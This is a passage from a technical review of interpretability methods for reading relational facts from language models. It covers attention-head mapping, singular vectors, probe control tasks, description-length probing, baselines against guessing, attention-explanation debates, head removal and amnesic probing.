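Elhelo and Geva also removed attention heads to see whether the models use them. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring ones to zero, up to 150 in most models, and compared the result with removing the same number of others at random. These are accuracies for Pythia 12B, an open model made for research:

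| Relation | Intact model | High-scoring attention heads removed | Random attention heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country and language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Object and superclass | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Adjective and comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The damage is fairly specific. Removing the attention heads for capitals changed accuracy on other relations only from 0.89 to 0.90, but removing those for comparatives lowered accuracy on other tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. In the Llama models, the effects were often smaller, but they exceeded both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations. The table therefore identifies attention heads that the models need for these relations, which a correlation with WordNet cannot establish. These heads may not store the facts, since they could also be passing on information from elsewhere.

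MAPS found all the attention heads that earlier studies had linked to copying names or recalling capitals in the two smaller versions of GPT-2, plus 71 others with similar scores. Many relations are spread over many heads, and one head often implements several relations. Between 20% and 36% of the heads with an identified function also suppress a relation, for example by making a country's capital less likely. Someone who looks only at the largest entries in the table would miss this suppression.

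A list of known pairs can't reveal a relation that nobody thought to test, so Elhelo and Geva also look for the tokens that each attention head affects most. For each token, they compute the ratio of its vector's length after multiplication by W_VO to its length before. They pick the 30 tokens with the highest ratios and list the top five entries in each of their rows. GPT-4o then describes any pattern it finds.

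GPT-4o identified a pattern in 62% of the attention heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head, for example, maps a period of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. In a sample of 107 heads with patterns, only 38% of the patterns concerned meaning. The rest were operations like capitalising a word or completing a fragment, so even this open-ended version returns few facts.

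The paper acknowledges several limitations. The table covers only relations between single tokens, so it has no row for a subject whose name spans several tokens, though the scores usually carried over when such names were tested in running text. The table can't represent idioms or the position of a word, and it is less informative about the early layers, which may work with features that don't correspond to words. MAPS also ignores the query and key matrices.

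### Singular vectors of attention heads

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) study the query and key matrices in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They look for directions that a model uses internally, whether or not there is a word for them, rather than translating weights into words.

Suppose Ω is the product of an attention head's query and key matrices. If r is the hidden state of the token that receives information and s that of the token it might attend to, their attention score before scaling is rᵀΩs. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this into separate terms:

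rᵀΩs = Σᵢ σᵢ (r · uᵢ)(vᵢ · s)

The numbers σᵢ are the singular values, and the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular vectors. Each term is large when r has a strong component along uᵢ and s has one along vᵢ. For instance, the BERT attention head that links direct objects to verbs might have a term where uᵢ represents "is a direct object" and vᵢ represents "is a verb". If so, one could tell from the head's weights what it responds to.

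Several earlier studies relied on singular vectors matching features in this way, without explaining why they would. The singular vectors of a matrix are always orthogonal, and there's no obvious reason why a model's features should be orthogonal too.

Franco and colleagues trained a small model in which they could observe the features directly. It had to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions and to attend from one token to another when the first contained feature A and the second contained feature B. After training, Ω had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along A and B. These two features had also become orthogonal to all the others, which reduces interference. A larger version with 20 pairs of features showed the same pattern.

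They also proved that the match is exact under certain conditions, mainly that the features are spread evenly in all directions. If the features are correlated, the singular vector is Σ⁻¹x instead of the feature x, where Σ describes the correlations. Σ⁻¹x can point in a different direction from x, but the match is still approximately right if the features don't overlap too much.

No one knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, a high attention score should come from only a few terms of the sum. They report that this holds in GPT-2 and Pythia. The evidence is encouraging but indirect, because finding that only a few terms matter doesn't establish what those terms mean.

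*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) automatically generates descriptions of the three strongest singular vectors of every attention head in Llama-3.2-1B. It adapts a method made for sparse autoencoders, which learn features from a model's hidden states. Each description is based on texts that activate the vector, so this step requires input, unlike the decomposition itself.

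*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) analyses CLIP, a model that connects images with text, using only its weights. It pairs the directions an attention head reads with those it writes, and compares both with a list of known concepts. In many heads the two are closely related. One head specialises in letters, with separate directions for "C", "M" and "S". The results largely agree with those of an earlier method that relied on sample images. Because the new method needs no samples, it can't miss a concept just because the samples left it out, but the concept still has to be on the comparison list.

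### Unlabelled links, hierarchies and chosen relations

These readouts return quite different things, and most of them get the name of the relation from somewhere other than the model:

| Readout | What it returns | Where the relation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet probe | A tree of concepts | Labelled pairs from WordNet |
| State clouds | A hierarchy by generality | Fixed in advance as "more abstract than" |
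| Linear formula | The object for a given subject | Eight examples and a prompt |
| MAPS with known pairs | A score for each attention head | A list of pairs |
| MAPS with the most affected tokens | Pairs of tokens | A description by another model |
| Singular vectors | Pairs of directions without labels | A later description, if any |

The linear formula comes closest to recovering (Dylan, occupation, songwriter). Given Dylan and the occupation relation, it can produce the first token of "songwriter", although for occupations it matches GPT-J only about half the time. Building a whole knowledge graph this way would require listing every subject and relation beforehand. The graph could reveal many objects the model has stored, but no relation missing from the list.

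A low score is also hard to interpret. If the formula fails for a company's CEO, the model may still predict the name correctly, as GPT-J often does. If MAPS finds no attention head for a relation, the relation may involve names that span several tokens or depend on the MLP layers. Singular vectors can be examined without a list of relations, but it can be unclear which relation a vector represents. For example, a direction that responds to Dylan in one token and to songwriters in another could stand for his occupation, his influences or the people he worked with.

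## Control experiments that test whether a readout's score comes from the model

A readout can score well even if its answers don't come from the model. If it has trained parameters, it may have learned the answers from its own training examples. Even an untrained readout may benefit from answers that are easy to guess. If 60 of the 100 musicians in a test set are singers, a readout that returns "singer" for everyone is right 60% of the time without using a language model. Researchers have developed control experiments for both problems, though mostly for grammar rather than facts.

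### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate what a probe learns from what the hidden states contain. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe takes one word's hidden state and picks one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Their control task uses the same words and labels, but each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that it keeps in every sentence, so "Dylan" might always be an adverb and "is" always a plural noun. Common labels are equally common in both tasks.

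Nothing about language determines these labels, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang therefore define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and prefer probes for which this difference is large. These are their results in percent for the first contextual layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
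|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. It has about 1.07 million parameters, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe, and evidently uses many of them to memorise words. Its 97.3% on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off units during training, but it didn't make the 1,000-unit probe more selective.

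In a second task, the probe had to find each word's governor. In the control version, every word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler bilinear probe got 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but according to its table that figure belongs to a version with dropout.)

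Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this. They also tested the linear probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. Its accuracy was 96.3%, almost as high as on the trained second layer, but its selectivity was lower, at 20.6.

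The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. The result from the untrained network gives reason for more caution, since its selectivity was fairly high even though its layers had learned nothing.

The random-label test needs some adaptation for facts. It detects memorisation because the test sentences contain words that the probe has already seen in training. If we assign each person a random occupation and test the probe on new people, even a huge probe can't do better than guessing. Keeping the entities in training and test apart, as Aspillaga and colleagues did with WordNet concepts, therefore rules out this kind of memorisation. But a probe could still learn patterns that carry over to new entities, for example that people called Giovanni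 tend to speak Italian, and this would work with any hidden states that preserve the name.

Random labels can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The real probes beat this control by 0.284 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For facts, an equivalent control would shuffle occupations among people of the same nationality and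 period.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. In their view, a probe should estimate the mutual information between a label T and a hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before the hidden state is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average loss can't fall below H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest one. On this account, restricting the probe just makes the estimate worse, and there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and hidden states that encode it.

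BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. Different sentences almost certainly produce different hidden states, so one could recover the sentence from its hidden states, and they must contain just as much information about the label. The same holds for an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. By this argument, a perfect probe would measure a property of English, not of BERT.

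Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. The initial uncertainty about the type of grammatical link between two English words was 4.48 bits, and it fell to 1.00 with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. BERT's advantage of 0.55 bits is 12% of the initial uncertainty, the largest share among the 11 languages tested. For parts of speech, BERT was ahead in only five languages. In the others, its estimated reduction in uncertainty was slightly smaller than fastText's, which is impossible in theory and reflects the probe's limited training data.

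They also object to the control task itself because its ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that hidden states can't help with a random task, since they identify the word and the random label depends only on the word. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.80 points less than on the real ones. That was the lowest selectivity in the comparison, though another test in the same paper conflicted with this result.

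On the information-theoretic view, the name "Bob Dylan" already contains all the information about his occupation, because the name determines the occupation. The hidden states of an untrained model contain it too. But to extract this information, a probe would need to have learned Dylan's occupation from its own training data, which a readout of the model should exclude. The important question for facts is therefore how much the probe has to contribute. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make information easier to extract and call for a rigorous definition of ease, but they don't attempt one.

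### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. The receiver also needs the probe, so a more complicated probe adds more bits to the total.

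In the online version, nobody has to send the probe. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without one, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on this block, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until the end. The total cost is

t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the next one. Take two possible labels and blocks of ten. The first block costs 10 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.9, that block costs only 1.5 bits. With random labels for new items, it would cost another 10. Patterns that a probe can learn from a few examples therefore produce short codes.

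Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors without context, the probe was 93.7% accurate on the real labels and 96.3% on the random ones, so by accuracy the random labels looked better encoded. But the description length, which is the amount of data needed to send the labels, was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. On the first contextual layer, the gap was much wider, with 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings on the word vectors, accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight, while description length never did.

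They also replaced ELMo's contextual layers with random ones, kept the trained word vectors, and compared the two versions on seven tasks. In one task, which resembles triple extraction, the probe chooses among 19 labels for the relation between two marked phrases, such as "shaman" and "herbs" in "The shaman cured him with herbs".

| Hidden states | Accuracy (%) | Online code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
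| ELMo's word vectors | 55.8 | 15.9 |
| Random first layer | 69.1 | 11.8 |
| Trained first layer | 75.2 | 8.8 |

Adding the trained layer improves accuracy by 19.4 points, but adding the random layer instead improves it by 13.3. The random layer mixes in information about neighbouring words, which the probe learns to use. Training accounts for a larger share of the improvement when measured by description length, though the random layer still accounts for more than half of the reduction. A code can also be short because one label is very common, so a comparison with constant guessing is still needed.

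### Choosing a probe by symmetry

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) start from the fact that two models can produce identical outputs while using different coordinates for their hidden states. They prove that, under standard technical conditions, such coordinates in the final layer can differ only by an invertible affine transformation, which combines operations like rotating, stretching and shifting. They argue that the choice of coordinates shouldn't affect what a family of probes can detect. If the family must also have a limited number of parameters, the only candidates are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1, and the squared distances in Hewitt and Manning's probe have degree 2.

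The difference matters for triples. Suppose a linear probe sees the hidden states of a person and an occupation. It should accept Dylan with songwriter and Picasso with painter, but reject the swapped pairs. A linear score is a sum, f(person) + g(occupation). The scores of the two correct pairs therefore add up to

f(Dylan) + f(Picasso) + g(songwriter) + g(painter)

and so do the scores of the two wrong pairs. The probe can't make both correct scores positive and both wrong ones negative. A degree-2 probe can, because it can multiply a property of the person by a property of the occupation.

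Lee and Kondor observed this effect in subject-verb agreement, which depends on whether two words are both singular or both plural. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear combination of features reached an AUROC of 0.755, and a restricted degree-2 combination reached 0.955. A relation between two entities may therefore be present even if a linear probe fails to find it.

However, a probe can still memorise its training data even if the symmetry argument holds. For hidden states of 768 numbers, a linear probe with one output has 769 coefficients and an unrestricted degree-2 probe has 296,065. Even with the much smaller set of features used for agreement, the unrestricted probe scored at least 0.995 on its training data but only 0.872 on new examples. The proof also applies only to the final layer. Readouts of facts tend to work best in the middle layers, which Lee and Kondor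 acknowledge may have different symmetries.

### Guessable objects and interchangeable relations

If the answers are easy to guess, a high score doesn't show that they came from the model, whichever probe is used. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained linear decoders similar to the formula of Hernandez and colleagues, mainly on GPT-J. Across 79 relations, the decoders found the right object for 42% of new subjects on average. Always answering with a relation's most common object would have been right 30% of the time. The decoders beat this guess in 49 relations, tied with it in 8 and did worse in the other 22.

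Christ and colleagues also applied each decoder to the subjects of every other relation. The decoders for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, scoring about 0.65 in any combination. Several decoders that return countries could also replace each other. The researchers conclude that the decoders mostly extract broad properties, such as gender or an associated country. The object of a triple obtained this way may well come from the model, but the relation can be more specific than anything the decoder distinguishes.

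In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, university names were again easy to guess. OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula that always predicts this word would match the model 59% of the time. For four other relations, the researchers removed the part of the linear formula that depends on the subject, leaving a constant answer. The full formula was right for 12 of 22 countries' capitals and 22 of 24 athletes' sports, while the constant answer was right for none of the capitals and 6 of the sports. The subject's hidden state clearly contributes for these relations.

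The same paper found that one can partly predict how well the formula works without knowing the relation. The researchers measured which words a subject's hidden state promotes after the neutral prompt "is known for". Across 28 relations, the rank of the model's answer among these words correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. They think a relation is easy to decode if the model already strongly associates its object with the subject. But they chose each formula's layer and scaling using the same subjects they tested it on, so the faithfulness scores are probably somewhat too high.

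*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that facts can be read linearly from the subjects' hidden states in five language models. It repeats the test on T-REx to rule out quirks of its own dataset. This check is useful, but it wouldn't catch guessing if the same objects are common in both datasets.

### A constant guess of "French"

*Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2026), a self-published preprint from July that has not been peer reviewed, is the clearest case of a constant guess undermining a result. It reads facts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and checks them against a knowledge graph with 66.4 million links. For each of six relations, a linear map learned from 2,000 examples predicts the object's vector from the subject's. The readout's answer is the candidate entity, out of 16,648, nearest to that predicted vector.

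On 250 new subjects per relation, the correct object was among the ten nearest candidates 89.6% of the time for native language, 79.2% for continent and 73.2% for citizenship. Searching near the subject's own vector, without the map, gave 0% for all three. For capitals, the result was 24.4% with the map and 22.4% without it, so the map added very little. These figures are for the best settings for each relation.

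A second step, the gate, accepts a proposed fact only if the knowledge graph connects subject and object through at least two independent paths, without using the relation being checked. The gate accepted 55 native-language facts, all correct, and rejected every proposal for 12 invented entities.

A later test proposed "French" as the native language of every subject. The gate accepted 63 of these proposals, and 56 of them (88.9%) were correct, one more than the readout had produced. The gate only checks whether two entities are related, and people who speak French have many other connections to France. With this kind of comparison, none of the six relations met the standards set in advance. The preprint retracts the 55 out of 55 as a measure of the method's success.

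This doesn't directly refute the 89.6%, which counts any of ten candidates and doesn't involve the gate. But searching near the subject's own vector is an easy baseline to beat, because a person's vector has little reason to be close to a language's. Always proposing the ten most common languages would be a better comparison. Some evidence also suggests that the readout does more than guess. After excluding very common objects, it produced 696 facts from 62,000 subjects, compared with 32 when it used the wrong subject and 1 with a random direction. External sources covered only 107 of a sample of 400 facts, and 90.7% of those 107 were correct.

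The preprint retracts two other results, this time because the search was much wider than the comparison. In one, a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features seemed to have 41 that matched a class of entity with at least 90% precision, but random directions produced 23 such matches under the same test. One class made up 63% of the data and was easy to separate from the rest. Also, with so many features, a 5% false-positive rate would let more than 1,200 pass by chance. After correction, no feature passed. The preprint attributes this to having only about eight usable examples per feature, so it doesn't conclude that such features are absent.

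The other result, about single neurons in the MLP layers, disappeared when the control included as many random directions as there were neurons. For each of 13 programming idioms, a search of about 396,000 neurons found some that appeared to promote the relevant words, while the original control found none among 500 random directions. If one random direction in 10,000 looks convincing by chance, 500 attempts will probably find none and 396,000 will find about 40. With equal numbers, the real neurons did between 0.7 and 1.8 times as well as the random directions.

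Choosing the best layer has a similar effect on a smaller scale. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled the labels of probes that predict whether a model's medical answer is correct. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to chance, but in one case the best layer reached 0.622. With real labels, the scores were between 0.710 and 0.770. Because shuffling also destroys any link between the labels and a spurious pattern, it can't establish the paper's conclusion that the probe reads correctness and not such a pattern.

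### Controls for a triple readout

A study that reads triples from a language model should include at least four controls. Some of the readouts described so far had one or two of them:

| Control | What it can expose | Who used it or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Scores that come from the input words or from the probe | Clark and colleagues, Htut and colleagues, Chizhikova and colleagues |
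| Shuffled or uniform attention | A search that returns good triples whatever the weights | Yang and colleagues, with trivial links |
| Most frequent object per relation | Guessing | Christ and colleagues, *Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* |
| Held-out entities | Memorised answers | Aspillaga and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, Christ and colleagues, *Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* |

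The second control, shuffling the attention, is the one most obviously missing for MaMa. A proper shuffle permutes the weights within each row, so that a token still has one large weight and many small ones, but they no longer fall on the right words. In GPT-2, each token's weights can be permuted only among the tokens it can see.

The third control also needs a different form for MaMa. MaMa takes its objects from the sentence, so the relation is the easy part to guess. If a sentence mentions a person and a profession, "occupation" is a good guess whatever the attention weights are. The right baseline therefore predicts the most frequent relation for each combination of entity types.

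Testing on held-out entities works best alongside an untrained-model control, because a readout from an untrained model would also benefit from names that hint at the answer, such as Giovanni. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of moral judgements, lists two further checks as standard, holding out particular words and testing the probe on paraphrases. Both would be easy to adopt for facts.

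An untrained model lacks everything a trained one has learned, so comparing the two can't show that a particular fact came from training. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text, once with all the text and once without the sentences that mention the tested subjects. Removing those sentences lowered accuracy on capitals in Persian from 96% to 48%. The remaining accuracy may come from the earlier English training or, for relations like religion with only eight possible answers, partly from guessing. The study measured the models' answers, but one could apply an internal readout to the same two models and check whether its score also falls.

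## Intervention experiments on what the model uses to recall a fact

Control experiments can show that a readout's score comes from the model, but not that the model uses the extracted information. To test whether it does, researchers change something inside the model and check whether its answer changes. The first such experiments on attention started a debate about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all.

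### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if large attention weights pick out the words responsible for a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving them to other words should change the prediction.

Most of the models were bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and updates a running summary, called the hidden state, at each word. A single attention layer on top gives each word one weight, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of the hidden states. The tasks included classifying film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes and answering questions about news articles. None of the models was BERT or GPT-2, so the results don't automatically apply to transformers.

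To test the first expectation, Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to each word. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 if the two orderings match and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for messages about hockey and baseball. In a simpler model, where each hidden state represents a single word without its context, it was about 0.65 for both sets of texts.

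This difference may arise because an LSTM's hidden state for "was" can contain information about a nearby "waste", so a large weight on "was" may bring in information about "waste". Transformers also mix information between words in every layer, so the same problem should apply to them, particularly in the last layer, which MaMa reads.

For the second expectation, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. In one negative film review, the model originally put a large weight on "waste", but shuffling changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01. For the same review, they found a set that emphasised "was" and left the prediction unchanged. All the datasets contained many such cases. The main exception was patients with diabetes, where shuffling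 the weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights directly, separately for each text. A trained model computes these weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the model, and nobody had shown that any model would produce the alternative weights. It's also not surprising that alternatives exist, since an average film review has 179 tokens, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one number to keep constant.

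They repeated the experiments with the same kind of LSTM and first checked whether the tasks needed attention. With equal weights for all words, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles. If a model does equally well without learned attention, we learn little about attention in general by rearranging its weights, so they dropped the two datasets where it mattered least. They also trained eight models from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between these models anyway, which makes the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less striking.

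Next, they trained a rival model for each dataset to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. Its loss for each text was

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. This worked, so a model really can learn a different attention pattern and still make nearly the same predictions. But they then gave the weights from both models to a much simpler network that sees each word without its context. The table shows the simple network's F1 with weights from different sources. The last row gives the F1 of the rival LSTM itself.

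| | Diabetes | Anemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights the simple network learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the rival LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Rival LSTM's own predictions | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

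On full film reviews, the rival LSTM performs as well as the original, but the simple network does worse with the rival's attention weights than with equal weights. Presumably the rival's hidden states carry information from the important words to the positions it attends to, and the simple network can't move information between positions. The original weights seem to identify important words, since they help a network that has nothing else in common with the LSTM. The exception is anemia, where the rival's weights work as well as the original's.

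Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but they accept that rival models should worry anyone looking for the one true account of how a model reaches its prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* is therefore too strong a title, but the paper's warning applies to readouts of facts, which need that true account. *Order in the Court* (2021), a later comparison of explanation methods, mentions a more practical objection by Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions when methods designed to measure a word's importance already exist.

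Neither side tested relations between words. For a triple, the equivalent experiment would shuffle attention weights while the model runs and check whether its answer about Dylan changes. The shuffled-attention control proposed for MaMa would instead change the attention matrix after the model has finished, so it would test only MaMa's search.

### Removing attention heads

Researchers can also remove whole attention heads from a transformer and measure how well it performs without them. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by setting a head's output to zero. They used BERT Base, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a large transformer that translates English into French.

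The part of the translation model that reads the English sentence has 96 attention heads. Removing them one at a time made a statistically significant difference to translation quality in only 8 cases, and 4 of those were improvements. In BERT, Michel and colleagues could reduce any single layer from 12 attention heads to one without a significant loss of accuracy. However, some layers of the translation model needed several heads. Keeping only the best head in the last layer of attention from the French output to the English input lowered the model's BLEU, a standard score for translations, by more than 13 points from about 36.

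Performance can drop sharply when heads are removed from many layers at once. Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a factor ξ, which is normally 1, and measured how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in ξ. They then removed heads, starting with those whose ξ affected the error least. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance dropped sharply.

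They describe most heads as "redundant given the rest of the model", so a head may be redundant only while other heads remain. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the score for "songwriter", and the score for "painter" is 1. Removing one head leaves "songwriter" ahead by 2 to 1, but removing both leaves it behind by 0 to 1. If we tested the heads one at a time, we would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

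This may also explain why Kovaleva and colleagues saw no loss in performance when they disabled single heads that matched semantic roles, while Elhelo and Geva eliminated Pythia's ability to recall capitals by removing a large group of heads. The tasks also differed, and judging whether one sentence follows from another may not require any particular fact.

### How much a token contributes

Even when an attention head matters, its largest weight may not point to the token that contributes most, because the value vectors also differ in length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output for token i as

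Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. They propose measuring a token's contribution by the length (norm) of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 then contributes 0.06. Another token with a weight of only 0.1 and a vector of length 2.0 contributes 0.2, more than three times as much.

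Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT Base, on the same Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The separator tokens again received very large weights, but their vectors were so short that they contributed little. Across all heads, the rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69. This supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. For commas and full stops, the correlation was −0.25, and for ordinary tokens it was close to zero (−0.06). The weight still leaves out vector length, though, which typically varies by about 22% around its average.

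BERT also tends to give more common words shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and its vector's length, while the attention weight hardly depends on frequency. This could be a problem for a program like MaMa, because many relations consist of common words such as "is" and "in", which may connect two phrases grammatically while contributing little to the hidden states.

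Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to determine which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights alone and 25.0% with the correction, which multiplies the weights by the vectors. The error rate of fast_align, a conventional alignment program, was 28.4%. MaMa, IELM and DeepEx could use the same correction without additional training.

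The length of a token's contribution doesn't show whether another contribution cancels it. If two tokens contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each contribution has length 1, but their sum is (0, 0). Length is also measured on a normal run, without any intervention, so a large contribution from "Dylan" could be irrelevant to the model's answer.

### Removing a property from hidden states

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a direct test of whether a model uses a property that a probe detects in its hidden states. If the model relies on the property to predict words, erasing it from the hidden states should make the predictions worse.

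The researchers first train a linear probe to predict the property, then remove the directions in the hidden states that the probe uses. For example, if the probe uses only the first component, the hidden state (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). A new probe may still be able to predict the property from other directions, so they repeat the procedure until a probe does no better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

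The table gives their results for the last layer of BERT Base, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. The intact model predicted 94% of the words correctly. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
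| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe can tell quite reliably whether a word starts a phrase, but BERT predicts words slightly better when this information is removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy has almost no correlation with how much removing the property harms word prediction. A property can therefore be easy to read from a model that doesn't rely on it, at least at that point.

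There is good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information, because removing it does much more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that the type of grammatical link is important, but the random control casts doubt on this. Removing that information takes out 738 of 768 directions, which leaves almost nothing, and removing as many random directions lowers accuracy nearly as much. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal, which by their own criterion is no evidence that BERT uses the information.

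The test with visible words is also fairly easy, since BERT mostly has to reproduce a word it can see. When the words are hidden, BERT predicts 57.71% of them correctly. Removing the directions for phrase starts lowers this to 56.89%, and removing those for phrase ends lowers it to 56.19%. Removing random directions instead gives 57.46% and 57.27%, respectively. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it guesses a word from context.

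Later layers can apparently reconstruct a property that was erased from an earlier one, because the erasure removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about 12 part-of-speech categories from one of the first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If the model's predictions don't change after such an erasure, the model may have recovered the information.

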